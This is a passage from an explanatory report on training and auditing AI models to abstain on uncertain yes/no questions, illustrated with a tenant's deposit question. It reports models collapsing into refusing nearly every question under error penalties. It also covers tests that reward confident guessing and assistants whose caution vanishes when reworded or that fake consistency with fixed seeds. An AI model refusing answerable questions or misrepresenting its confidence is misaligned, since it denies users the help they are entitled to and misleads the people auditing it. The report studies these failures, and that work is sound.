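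They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that large penalties would not destabilise training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 90% target, accuracy was therefore still about nine percentage points too low.

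### Why a penalty can make a model refuse everything

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested error penalties with a small model on school arithmetic problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining would score equally at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at several penalties above and below this value.

| Penalty as a multiple of 2.34 | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share of problems on which the trained model abstained |
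|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At four times the critical penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training, although a sensible rule would have kept those answers. The model trained at 1.25 times the critical penalty avoided this because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other before the model stopped answering.

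This collapse has two causes. The first is that when most training questions are too hard to be worth answering, the model becomes more likely to abstain in general, even on questions it can answer, because it doesn't learn a separate rule for each question. Che and colleagues showed this with a model of the same size on factual questions. On 500 questions where the model was highly accurate, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, yet when they forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the rewards from the difficult questions in the training set, the median stayed at 100%.

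The other cause keeps the model from recovering. Let g be the chance that it answers, v the log-odds of answering and v₀ the log-odds before training. Developers usually add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of this penalty, Che and colleagues show that the combined push on v is proportional to

g(1−g) × [expected score for answering − β(v − v₀)]

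The factor g(1−g) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward for answering and the pull back towards the original model are therefore both about 250 times weaker in the second case, however good the model's answers would be. A model that almost never answers has little chance to learn that it would have been right.

The usual training chart shows average reward, which can rise even as the model collapses into refusing every question. If a model is right 60% of the time and L is 4, answering everything scores −1 on average and refusing everything scores 0. A developer who watched only the average reward would think the training was working.

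A collapse isn't always permanent. A larger model in Che and colleagues' experiments had almost stopped answering by step 10, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although not on every question. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the model trained with L at 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. A model trained with L at 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

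Collapse can also occur without a penalty for wrong answers if abstaining earns a small reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. In theory, the model should have attempted any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right, but it refused 99.9% of questions. It had not yet learned to search well, and refusing was much easier than learning to do so.

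### Keeping the model answering

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to give the model less credit for abstaining on questions it could probably answer. They first measured how often an earlier version got each question right. If that share is s, the basic reward for abstaining is

1 − s^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that makes the model bolder as it gets smaller. With γ at 0.2, a question that the earlier version got right 30% of the time pays 0.21 for an abstention, compared with 0.70 when γ is 1. The system also lowers the reward when the model is refusing too many questions overall, and raises it when it is refusing too few. For a model that had already learned to search, this raised the accuracy of its answers from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The measured success rates can still go stale, however, because the running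 adjustment corrects the total number of refusals and not the reward for each question.

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with generous terms and tightening them once the model has improved. On a harder version of their logic task, a model trained this way still recognised at least 67% of the underivable conclusions under the stricter terms. Models that started with the stricter terms fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered only to between 20% and 47% by the end. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a low penalty for mistakes and raise it later, but they tested the schedule only on the logic task.

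Che and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, in which the model answers every question during training and learns to report its confidence. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. Because the model never abstains in training, it can't learn to abstain on everything. In three runs with the small model, this increased coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both cases, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiments don't show that the model would state it reliably in words.

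### Leaving the answering model alone

If the threshold stays outside the model, a developer may not need to train the model to abstain. In October 2026, two groups compared abstention training with a separate component that decides which answers to release.

Zhang and colleagues, who had compared probes with semantic entropy, tested several methods on three models and three sets of factual questions. They adjusted each external selector to answer the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model, because a method can look better just by answering fewer questions. The table shows the average share of released answers that were wrong.

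| Abstention training method | After abstention training | Original model with a probe | Model trained only for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The unchanged original model therefore did better than two of the three training methods, but worse than TruthRL. TruthRL did better because it gave more correct answers, not because it chose better when to abstain. When TruthRL abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time, about the same as the 85% for answers withheld because of high semantic entropy. Ordinary training for accuracy could provide the same benefit, and adding a probe to a model trained that way gave a slightly lower error rate than TruthRL.

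An external threshold also makes coverage adjustable, which TruthRL did not. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, but in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. The probe needs refitting after the model changes, because accuracy training often weakens other signs of confidence. This is another form of the stale-label problem, but fitting a small classifier takes far less work than fine-tuning the model again.

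Terven and colleagues kept the answering model, Qwen3-14B, fixed. They trained a separate set of weights on 8,000 examples to estimate whether its answers were right, and released an answer only if the estimate passed a threshold. On trivia questions, this selector released more answers than their earlier method based on the model's "True" and "False" logits (30.9% against 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). Training three selectors took under two hours. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24 hours, and the changes tested in them produced no consistent improvement.

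The selector did not transfer well to a second set of questions, taken from Google searches. On these, 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong, and its average score was lower than it would have been had it abstained on every question. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it only on trivia, so lease disputes would probably need their own selector.

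## What does withholding unstable answers cost the user?

When an assistant withholds unstable answers, users have to wait for the extra samples, but their main loss is the right answers it withholds. If a model is calibrated, its more likely answer to a yes/no question is right at least half the time, so withholding it loses at least one right answer for every mistake it prevents, and usually more. The assistant can avoid most of this loss by telling the user which way it leans and how strongly. But this can do harm if users ignore how weak the leaning is, or if it stops them from asking somebody better informed.

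### Right answers lost per mistake avoided

Suppose an assistant with a calibrated model gets 100 questions like the tenant's and would answer yes to each 70% of the time. If it always gives the majority answer, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it withholds all 100 answers, the user avoids the 30 wrong answers but loses the 70 right ones, or about 2.3 right answers for each wrong one avoided. For a stability of s (the majority answer's share), the ratio is s/(1−s).

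| Stability | Right answers lost per 100 withheld | Mistakes avoided | Right answers lost per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 19 |

If a refusal does the user neither good nor harm, the last column is also the break-even value of L, the ratio of a mistake's harm to a right answer's benefit. Withholding the tenant's verdict is better than giving it only if a mistake does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

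The ratio changes if the model isn't calibrated. If the majority answer is right on only 40 of the 100 questions, withholding avoids 60 mistakes and loses 40 right answers, which makes it much more worthwhile. As with voting, the developer needs to test the model on questions with known answers to tell which case applies.

Questions vary in stability. Suppose half of the assistant's questions have a stability of 95% and the other half 70%, and a gate that measures stability perfectly withholds every verdict in the less stable half. Without the gate, the assistant would give 82.5 right answers and 17.5 wrong ones per 100 questions. With it, the assistant would give 47.5 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones, so the gate would remove most of the mistakes but also 42% of the right answers.

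More samples wouldn't reduce this loss, because the gate in this example already uses each question's exact stability. At a stability of 70%, right and wrong answers get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The gate's AUROC is 0.72, near the low end of the range researchers report for real confidence scores.

### The trade-off curve

Yona and colleagues plotted this trade-off using simulated data. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% right and 25% wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, with an overlap chosen to resemble that of real models. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, and counted how many right and wrong answers would remain at every threshold.

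At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues estimate that this loss falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The table converts these figures into numbers of answers per 100 questions.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
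|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 | at least 71 | under 4 | 5 | under 7% |

The 5% target is again for errors as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. In the first row, about one in eight of the answers given is still wrong.

If scores were distributed as in the simulation, an assistant would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers to limit errors to 5% of the answers it gives. That figure depends on the few answers with the highest scores, where the simulation may not match a real model well.

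Because the scores are calibrated, the losses come entirely from right and wrong answers having overlapping scores. The simulation also includes answers with almost no chance of being right, and withholding those loses few right answers. A calibrated model's majority answers to yes/no questions include none of these, because each has at least a 50% chance of being right.

Some of the reported AUROC values come from models as old as GPT-4, and newer models may do better. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. A better confidence score would move an assistant down the table, towards smaller losses.

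### How often current models guess

Developers make very different choices between guessing and abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields that include health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

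In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 59% rate is not the share of questions it got wrong.

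The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

The best model for a user depends on L, the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Opus is best when L is below about 0.6, Carbon when it is between about 0.6 and 4, and Argon when it is above 4. A student revising for a quiz and a patient checking a dose could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

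Yona and colleagues wrote that developers are often unwilling to give up right answers for the sake of fewer mistakes. Argon is an exception, since it gave no full answer to about half of the questions. Nobody knows how many of those it would have got right if it had guessed, so the results don't show how much users lost through this caution.

None of these rates applies directly to the tenant's question, because a guess at a name or a date is usually wrong, while a calibrated model's guess between yes and no has at least an even chance of being right.

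### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame such guesses partly on the tests that developers use to compare models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of two models with the same knowledge, one that always guesses when unsure will score higher than one that answers "I don't know". Developers who want to top the rankings therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

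The incentive to guess is especially strong for yes/no questions. A random yes/no guess earns half a point on average, compared with 1/365 of a point for a random guess at a birthday. On 100 yes/no questions it knows nothing about, a model will score about 50 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

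One proposal is to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers, and to use the same penalties for wrong answers as in the confidence-target training described earlier. Some exams for people, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, also take off points for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because a hidden penalty would favour either bold or cautious models, depending on its size. They also want the target included in established tests, because a separate test for made-up facts would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

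Some scoring has changed since. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking replaced three older tests with new ones, including AA-Omniscience, which tests whether models can recall facts without guessing. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing wrongly. But the ranking also includes an updated version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know".

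Models have improved on AA-Omniscience too. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only 4 of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the test first appeared. The best net score then was 13, and Carbon scored 54 in October 2026, although the firm changed some of the questions in between.

Even this scoring wouldn't train a model to withhold a 14 to 6 verdict. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a mistake, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The weights in the overall ranking have a similar effect for a model with Argon's results, since one more right answer per 100 questions would raise its total by about 0.1 points and one more wrong answer would lower it by about as much. A test needs a confidence target well above 50% to reward abstention on yes/no questions.

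### Warnings that users find annoying or empty

Developers also face pressure to provide decisive answers because users prefer them. Yona and colleagues reply that a warning need not be intrusive if it applies only to the doubtful point.

Such warnings would also be rare under a disagreement gate. If 2% of an assistant's traffic is high-stakes yes/no questions and the gate flags half of them as unstable, only one reply in 100 will carry a warning.

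Yona and colleagues didn't test this argument on users. They acknowledge that their approach needs users who expect an assistant to express uncertainty and can interpret it. Their approach also doesn't solve the commercial problem, because a user may prefer a confident answer even when a hedged one would lead to a better decision. The tenant who gets an unqualified "Yes" may be satisfied and never learn that the deposit was recoverable.

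Hedging every answer would avoid the need to measure stability, but users couldn't tell which answers were less stable. Suppose again that half of 100 questions have a stability of 95% and half 70%, and that the assistant answers "probably" to all of them. The word is accurate on average, since 82.5% of the answers are right. But users who need to be at least 90% sure would have to check all 100 answers or accept the risk of not checking. If the assistant hedged only the less stable half, they would have to check only 50.

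### When the user has nobody to ask

A refusal helps most when it sends the user to someone who knows more, but many people have no one like that to ask. A tenant, for example, may be unable to afford a lawyer or may live far from the nearest advice service.

Suppose 100 tenants ask questions on which the model's majority answer is right 70% of the time. An adviser would be right 90% of the time, and tenants with neither an adviser nor an answer from the assistant would choose correctly half the time. The table shows how many of the 100 would end up with the right answer.

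| Tenants who can reach an adviser | Assistant refuses | Assistant gives a leaning, and all who can ask an adviser do | Assistant gives a leaning, and half of them don't bother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 | 74 | 72 |
| 50 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

If few tenants can reach an adviser, the leaning is much better than a refusal, whatever they do with it. If most can, the result depends on whether the leaning discourages them from asking. With these numbers, where k is the number who can reach an adviser and d is the share of them who don't bother after hearing a leaning, the leaning does better as long as

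k(1 + d) < 100

The assistant seldom knows either number. It can reduce d by telling the tenant which point is in doubt and who could settle it, even if it refuses to answer.

A refusal can be especially dangerous in a possible medical emergency, because it might leave the user at home waiting for better advice.

### Three replies to the same tenants

Counting right answers can still misstate what users gain, because some mistakes cost more than others. In the earlier example, the deposit is $1,500 and losing a claim costs $150. Of 100 tenants in this position, 70 would lose a claim and 30 would win.

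If the assistant tells all 100 tenants "Yes, the landlord can keep it" and they believe it, nobody claims or recovers anything. If it tells them the landlord has about a 70% chance of being right, and they work out that a claim is still worthwhile, all 100 will claim. The winners recover $45,000 and the losers pay $10,500, so the group gains $34,500. If the assistant refuses to give a verdict and half of the tenants claim anyway, the expected gain is $17,250.

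The refusal therefore does better than the flat yes here, even though the yes is right 70% of the time. It would also do better than a vague "probably yes" if that answer led tenants to give up. To be more useful than a refusal, the leaning has to include what the tenant needs to act on it: "There's about a 70% chance the landlord is right, but a claim costs little compared with your deposit, so it may still be worth making."

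## How can an outsider check whether an assistant follows such a rule?

An outsider can check much of an assistant's compliance by asking it the same questions many times and comparing how firmly it answers with how often its answers agree. Any ordinary user has enough access to do this. The test can expose an assistant that gives unqualified, contradictory answers, but it can't always distinguish a stable answer from one that the service has merely made repeatable, so the developer also has to disclose some facts. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for high-stakes yes/no questions.

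### Asking and coding

The auditor collects yes/no questions where a wrong answer could lead a user into a serious mistake, such as whether a landlord can keep a deposit or whether a patient can take two medicines together. They then ask the assistant each question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time, with memory off and other settings left as users get them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, advises against changing the temperature to make results less noisy. Doing so here would also reduce the variation the auditor wants to measure.

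The auditor codes each reply as a flat yes, a flat no, a qualified answer or a withheld answer, and notes whether each qualified answer leans yes or no. If the assistant has a gate, these replies have passed through it, so the auditor won't see the model's own 14 to 6 split. The table gives the average results of asking the tenant's question 20 times.

| Assistant | Flat yes | Flat no | Qualified | Withheld |
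|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Withholds the verdict unless four of five samples agree | 10.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 8.8 |
| States the split unless 16 of 20 samples agree | 4.8 | under 0.1 | 15.2 | 0 |

One contradiction doesn't prove that an assistant isn't following the four-of-five rule, because an assistant that follows it would still give at least one flat no in 46% of such tests. The rate at which two users get opposite flat answers is better evidence, since it would be 42% without the rule and 3% with it.

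To compare the assistant's wording with the model's underlying split between yes and no, the auditor needs replies from the same model without the gate. The developer may offer these through its API. If not, the auditor can compare the wording only with the verdicts that the gate lets through.

### How many replies are enough

If n replies all give the same verdict, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, a minority share above

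1 − 0.05^(1/n)

because with any larger share, n matching replies would occur less than 5% of the time. Sethi uses the same formula for experiments in which no outcome changes.

| Matching replies | Minority share ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

Twenty yeses in a row are therefore compatible with one tenant in eight getting a no.

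Estimating the share of yes answers takes more replies. The margin of error is widest when the share is 50%, and at that share a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 0.25 × (1.96/0.1)², or 96 replies. A margin of 5 points takes about 384.

The average flip rate takes much less work to estimate, because two replies to each of many questions are enough. If the auditor asks 400 questions twice and 60 of the pairs contradict each other, the estimate is 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points.

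More questions usually help more than more replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between questions, B, from the variation between replies to the same question, W. For N questions with K replies each, the variance of an average score is

(B + W/K) / N

so extra replies reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both. Suppose half of all tenancy questions have a stability of 95% and half 70%, which makes the average flip rate about 26%. With 800 replies to spend, asking 400 questions twice gives a margin of about 4 points, and asking 40 questions 20 times gives about 6.

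Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, found something similar in audits of which brands models recommend. One or two runs per question were enough to compare 250 different questions reliably, but data on five versions of a single question were too noisy to show how many runs were needed. Żatuchin recommends running a pilot to choose the number. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

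Asking a question twice reveals little about that question's stability. If an assistant gives its more common answer 70% of the time, two answers will match 58% of the time. An auditor can use pairs to estimate average stability across questions, then ask a smaller set of questions 20 to 100 times each. If that set includes questions chosen because their paired answers disagreed, the auditor should leave those pairs out of the new estimates, or the questions will look less stable than they are.

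The choice of questions also limits what the auditor can conclude. Ten questions about one lease are not ten independent tests, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas that widen the margin of error to account for this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. The same distinction applies to flip rates, so to say how often an assistant reverses its advice to tenants in general, the auditor has to sample questions that represent what tenants ask.

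A provider could notice the same question arriving 20 times in an hour, so the auditor may want to spread the requests over several days, though the service may change in the meantime. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this by repeatedly sending models under fixed names the same request to rank ten candidates. Agreement was almost the same for repeats on the same day (0.805) as for repeats on different days (0.800). Without the same-day figure, an auditor might have blamed all the disagreement on an update. None of the technical details that four providers returned with their replies predicted how stable the rankings would be. The agreement scores don't apply to yes/no answers, because a ranking of ten items can vary in far more ways.

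### Scoring the wording

The faithfulness score introduced earlier is one minus the gap between a reply's decisiveness and the model's confidence. In 2024, Yona and colleagues had a language model judge both, using 20 fresh samples per answer. The judge's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

A flat "Yes" to the tenant scores 0.7 and a flat "No" scores 0.3, so 20 replies, 14 "Yes" and 6 "No", average 0.58. When an assistant gives only flat answers to a question, its average score always equals one minus the flip rate.

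A plain average over many questions can make an assistant seem better at expressing doubt than it is. If 90 of 100 questions have a stability of 100% and the other ten 70%, an assistant that always gives the majority answer without expressing doubt will score 0.97. Yona and colleagues therefore also sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence, average the scores within each band, and give every band the same weight. An assistant that never expresses doubt then scores about 0.5. By this measure, the 2024 models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and at most 0.70 when asked to express uncertainty. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the typical score of current models at 0.5 to 0.7.

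That paper describes 0.5 as the score of an assistant whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but some such assistants would score higher. For example, an assistant could say "maybe" to everything, conveying a 50% chance each time. If its confidence levels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the conveyed chance and its confidence would be 0.25. Its score would then be 0.75, which is higher than the scores of most current models.

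The baseline also changes on yes/no questions, because the majority answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5. An assistant that always states that answer flatly will score 0.75 on average across the possible confidence levels. The auditor should publish the result alongside the scores that always answering flatly and always hedging would have earned on the same questions.

Yona and colleagues' 2024 scores leave out questions that the model didn't answer. An assistant that declined every question on which its verdict might change if asked again, and answered the rest without hedging, could score close to 1, so its score needs to appear with the share of questions it answered.

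### Hedging words and hesitant reasoning

Knowing how consistent a model's answers usually are when it uses "likely" helps an outsider judge whether the word suits a 70% split. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged how consistent the model's sampled answers were when it used that phrase. They then tested how well this average predicted consistency when the model used the phrase again.

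For GPT-5, the prediction was off by a mean of 0.11 when the average came from the same set of questions, and by 0.26 when it came from a different set. The prediction was less accurate across sets for every model. An auditor therefore can't measure what an assistant means by "likely" on medical questions and assume it means the same on questions about leases.

The phrases also had similar averages, so a model's choice between "likely" and "possibly" may mean little. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but this was partly because unhedged answers counted as a separate category. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An outsider can probably learn more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

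Models that reason at length can sound unsure for other reasons. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning text of seven models step by step in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. When they measured confidence by repeated sampling, the two models in the main comparison averaged 0.66 and 0.67. On legal questions, the averages were 0.68 and 0.71. These scores cover only the range of confidence each model used, so 0.5 isn't the right baseline here either. The same text averaged 0.73 to 0.78 when the researchers estimated confidence from activations or token probabilities instead.

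Gani and colleagues also compared two small models with versions trained further on long reasoning. The extra training added hesitation and self-correction to the text without a matching fall in internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score based on activations fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Prompts designed to make models express their confidence faithfully barely changed the average score.

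An auditor can't apply these figures to the reply the tenant reads, because the researchers scored the reasoning, which users often don't see. They also started each new sample partway through that reasoning, which tends to understate how often complete answers would reverse.

### Do models obey a rule stated in the prompt?

Another test is to tell a model the rule and see whether it complies. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with 12 versions of small open models and 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt gave a target t and a scoring rule of t for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

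With the target at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", this rose to 91%. Yet the models did not abstain more when the target was stricter. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. An auditor who only counted abstentions with the line in place might have mistakenly concluded that the models were following a strict rule.

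Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent rule could explain. A model that declines a question at a target of 50% shouldn't answer it at 75%, unless the prompt has changed its belief about the answer. On average, 13.5% of the questions produced such a reversal, and for one version the figure was 40%. An outsider can run this check on any assistant that accepts a stated target.

A model's ignorance of its own chance of being right doesn't fully explain why it fails to comply. Moon gave models a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the target exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but eight others with up to 32 billion also barely changed how often they abstained when the target rose. The results don't show what leading commercial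 models would do.

The results also depended on what counted as an abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, assessed the whole reply, while a simpler program checked only the first sentence. Without the extra line, 12.7% of replies abstained in the first sentence and another 7.7% did so only later. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions came after the first sentence, so the program found almost none.

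Grading with the program instead of the main grader changed two of Moon's conclusions. The main grader's results showed a weak link between the models' stated confidence and their decisions to answer, but the program's did not. The program also reversed the result of a test of whether the models declined more correct answers than a selector based on their own predictions of what they knew did. Part of the difference came from how the program marked answers right or wrong. In a check of 240 replies, the main grader matched the verified labels 97.1% of the time and the program 83.8%.

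Suppose an assistant tells a tenant, "Yes, the clause allows it. But I can't tell whether your text message counts as written notice, so don't rely on this." An auditor who codes only the first sentence would record a flat yes, while someone reading the whole reply would call the answer qualified or withheld. The auditor should publish the coding rule, have a second coder check a sample, and report any conclusion that changes under a different reasonable rule.

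### Passing without deserving to

A service that stores its replies or fixes its random seed can give the tenant 20 identical answers, even if the assistant's answers would otherwise vary. Long replies that match word for word are a sign of this. The auditor can also change an irrelevant detail each time, such as the tenant's name or the order of the facts. If the assistant would answer yes 70% of the time without a fixed seed, 20 such variants would produce about 14 yeses and 6 noes.

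An assistant's answers to two wordings of a question can also differ because of random sampling. To account for this, *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems that search documents, asks each question twice under each of two conditions. It counts a stable change only if the two answers within each condition agree and contradict the answers from the other condition. If an assistant says yes 70% of the time to both of an auditor's wordings, single answers to them will differ 42% of the time, but this test will find a false stable change only 9% of the time.

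Rewording the prompt can also show that an assistant's caution is superficial. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated target, and at a target of 75% the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered 93% to 94%.

Rewording the question won't reveal that a service takes a majority vote among many samples, because if each sample has a 70% chance of being yes, the majority will almost always be yes. An auditor can detect the vote only by seeing the individual samples or testing the model without it.

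An assistant might also hedge based on a question's topic. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. If an assistant hedges 60% of its answers about leases, the auditor should compare its hedging rates on stable and unstable lease questions. If both rates are 60%, tenants can't use the hedges to tell which answers might reverse.

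An auditor could apply a stricter test by checking whether an assistant's hedges match its own instability better than they match another model's. In a similar comparison, Moon's trained model was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a control trained on a different model's results, so Moon concluded that it had learned which questions are generally hard, not which ones it would itself get wrong. The split-court cases would suit this test because different models were mostly unstable on different cases.

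Training a model to agree with itself can also produce perfect faithfulness scores. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, without a hedge, scores 1 for both decisiveness and confidence. Developers can already train directly for a match between the two, as *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) does. The audit therefore needs questions with known answers, about half of them yes and half no, so that a habit of saying yes isn't mistaken for knowledge. For leases, these could be questions that a statute or a binding court decision clearly settles.

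Finally, a developer might advertise a gate that never acts. The checks in Sethi's test on 60 arithmetic problems never acted, but a check that acts on 1% of problems would still have a 55% chance of not acting in a test that size. The auditor therefore needs a record of how often the gate acted.

### When a test has too few mistakes

An auditor who can switch a gate on and off can test whether it makes answers more accurate. A gate that only replaces wrong answers can't improve more answers than the model originally got wrong. Sethi calls the number of originally wrong answers the error budget, and it can determine the outcome of a test before anyone runs it.

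The standard test counts the questions on which the gate changed the result. If the gate made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to help or harm, and the probability that all k changes go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^k. That is 12.5% for four changes, 6.25% for five and 3.1% for six, so a result needs at least six changes to be significant at the 5% level. The four mistakes in Sethi's arithmetic answers were therefore too few to give a significant result.

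An assistant that is wrong on 5% of questions will make about three mistakes in 60 questions. In 200, it has a 94% chance of making at least six, but the gate would have to correct nearly all of them for a test to detect its effect. Sethi calculates that a test needs 157 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gate that improves the results on 5% of questions. With 60 questions, the chance is 8%.

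A gate that withholds answers can't increase the number of right ones, so the auditor should count how many wrong answers and how many right ones it removes. It can't remove more wrong answers than the assistant first gave. If the aim is to prevent contradictory verdicts, the number of unstable questions limits how many it can prevent. An auditor who expects 5% of questions to be unstable should expect only about three in a set of 60. A small pilot beforehand would show this. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their study's requests would have revealed that their targets were unattainable.

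### What the developer would have to disclose

Query access doesn't reveal how the gate reached its decision, so an auditor would need the developer to publish or share:

- which questions it treats as high-stakes, and how often it misses them in its own tests
- how many samples the gate draws, with what settings and threshold
- whether the service stores replies, fixes seeds or takes majority votes
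- how often the gate qualified or withheld a verdict, for each subject
- the individual verdicts behind a random selection of answers, with users' details removed
- the dates of changes to the model or the service, including those made under the same model name

The individual verdicts matter most, because they would show whether a flat "Yes" came from 20 yeses or from 14.

OpenAI's published test of its *Model Spec* doesn't measure whether a model would reverse its answer if asked again. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document, including its rules on honesty. OpenAI samples one response to each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking grades that response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and it passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. Pass rates range from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

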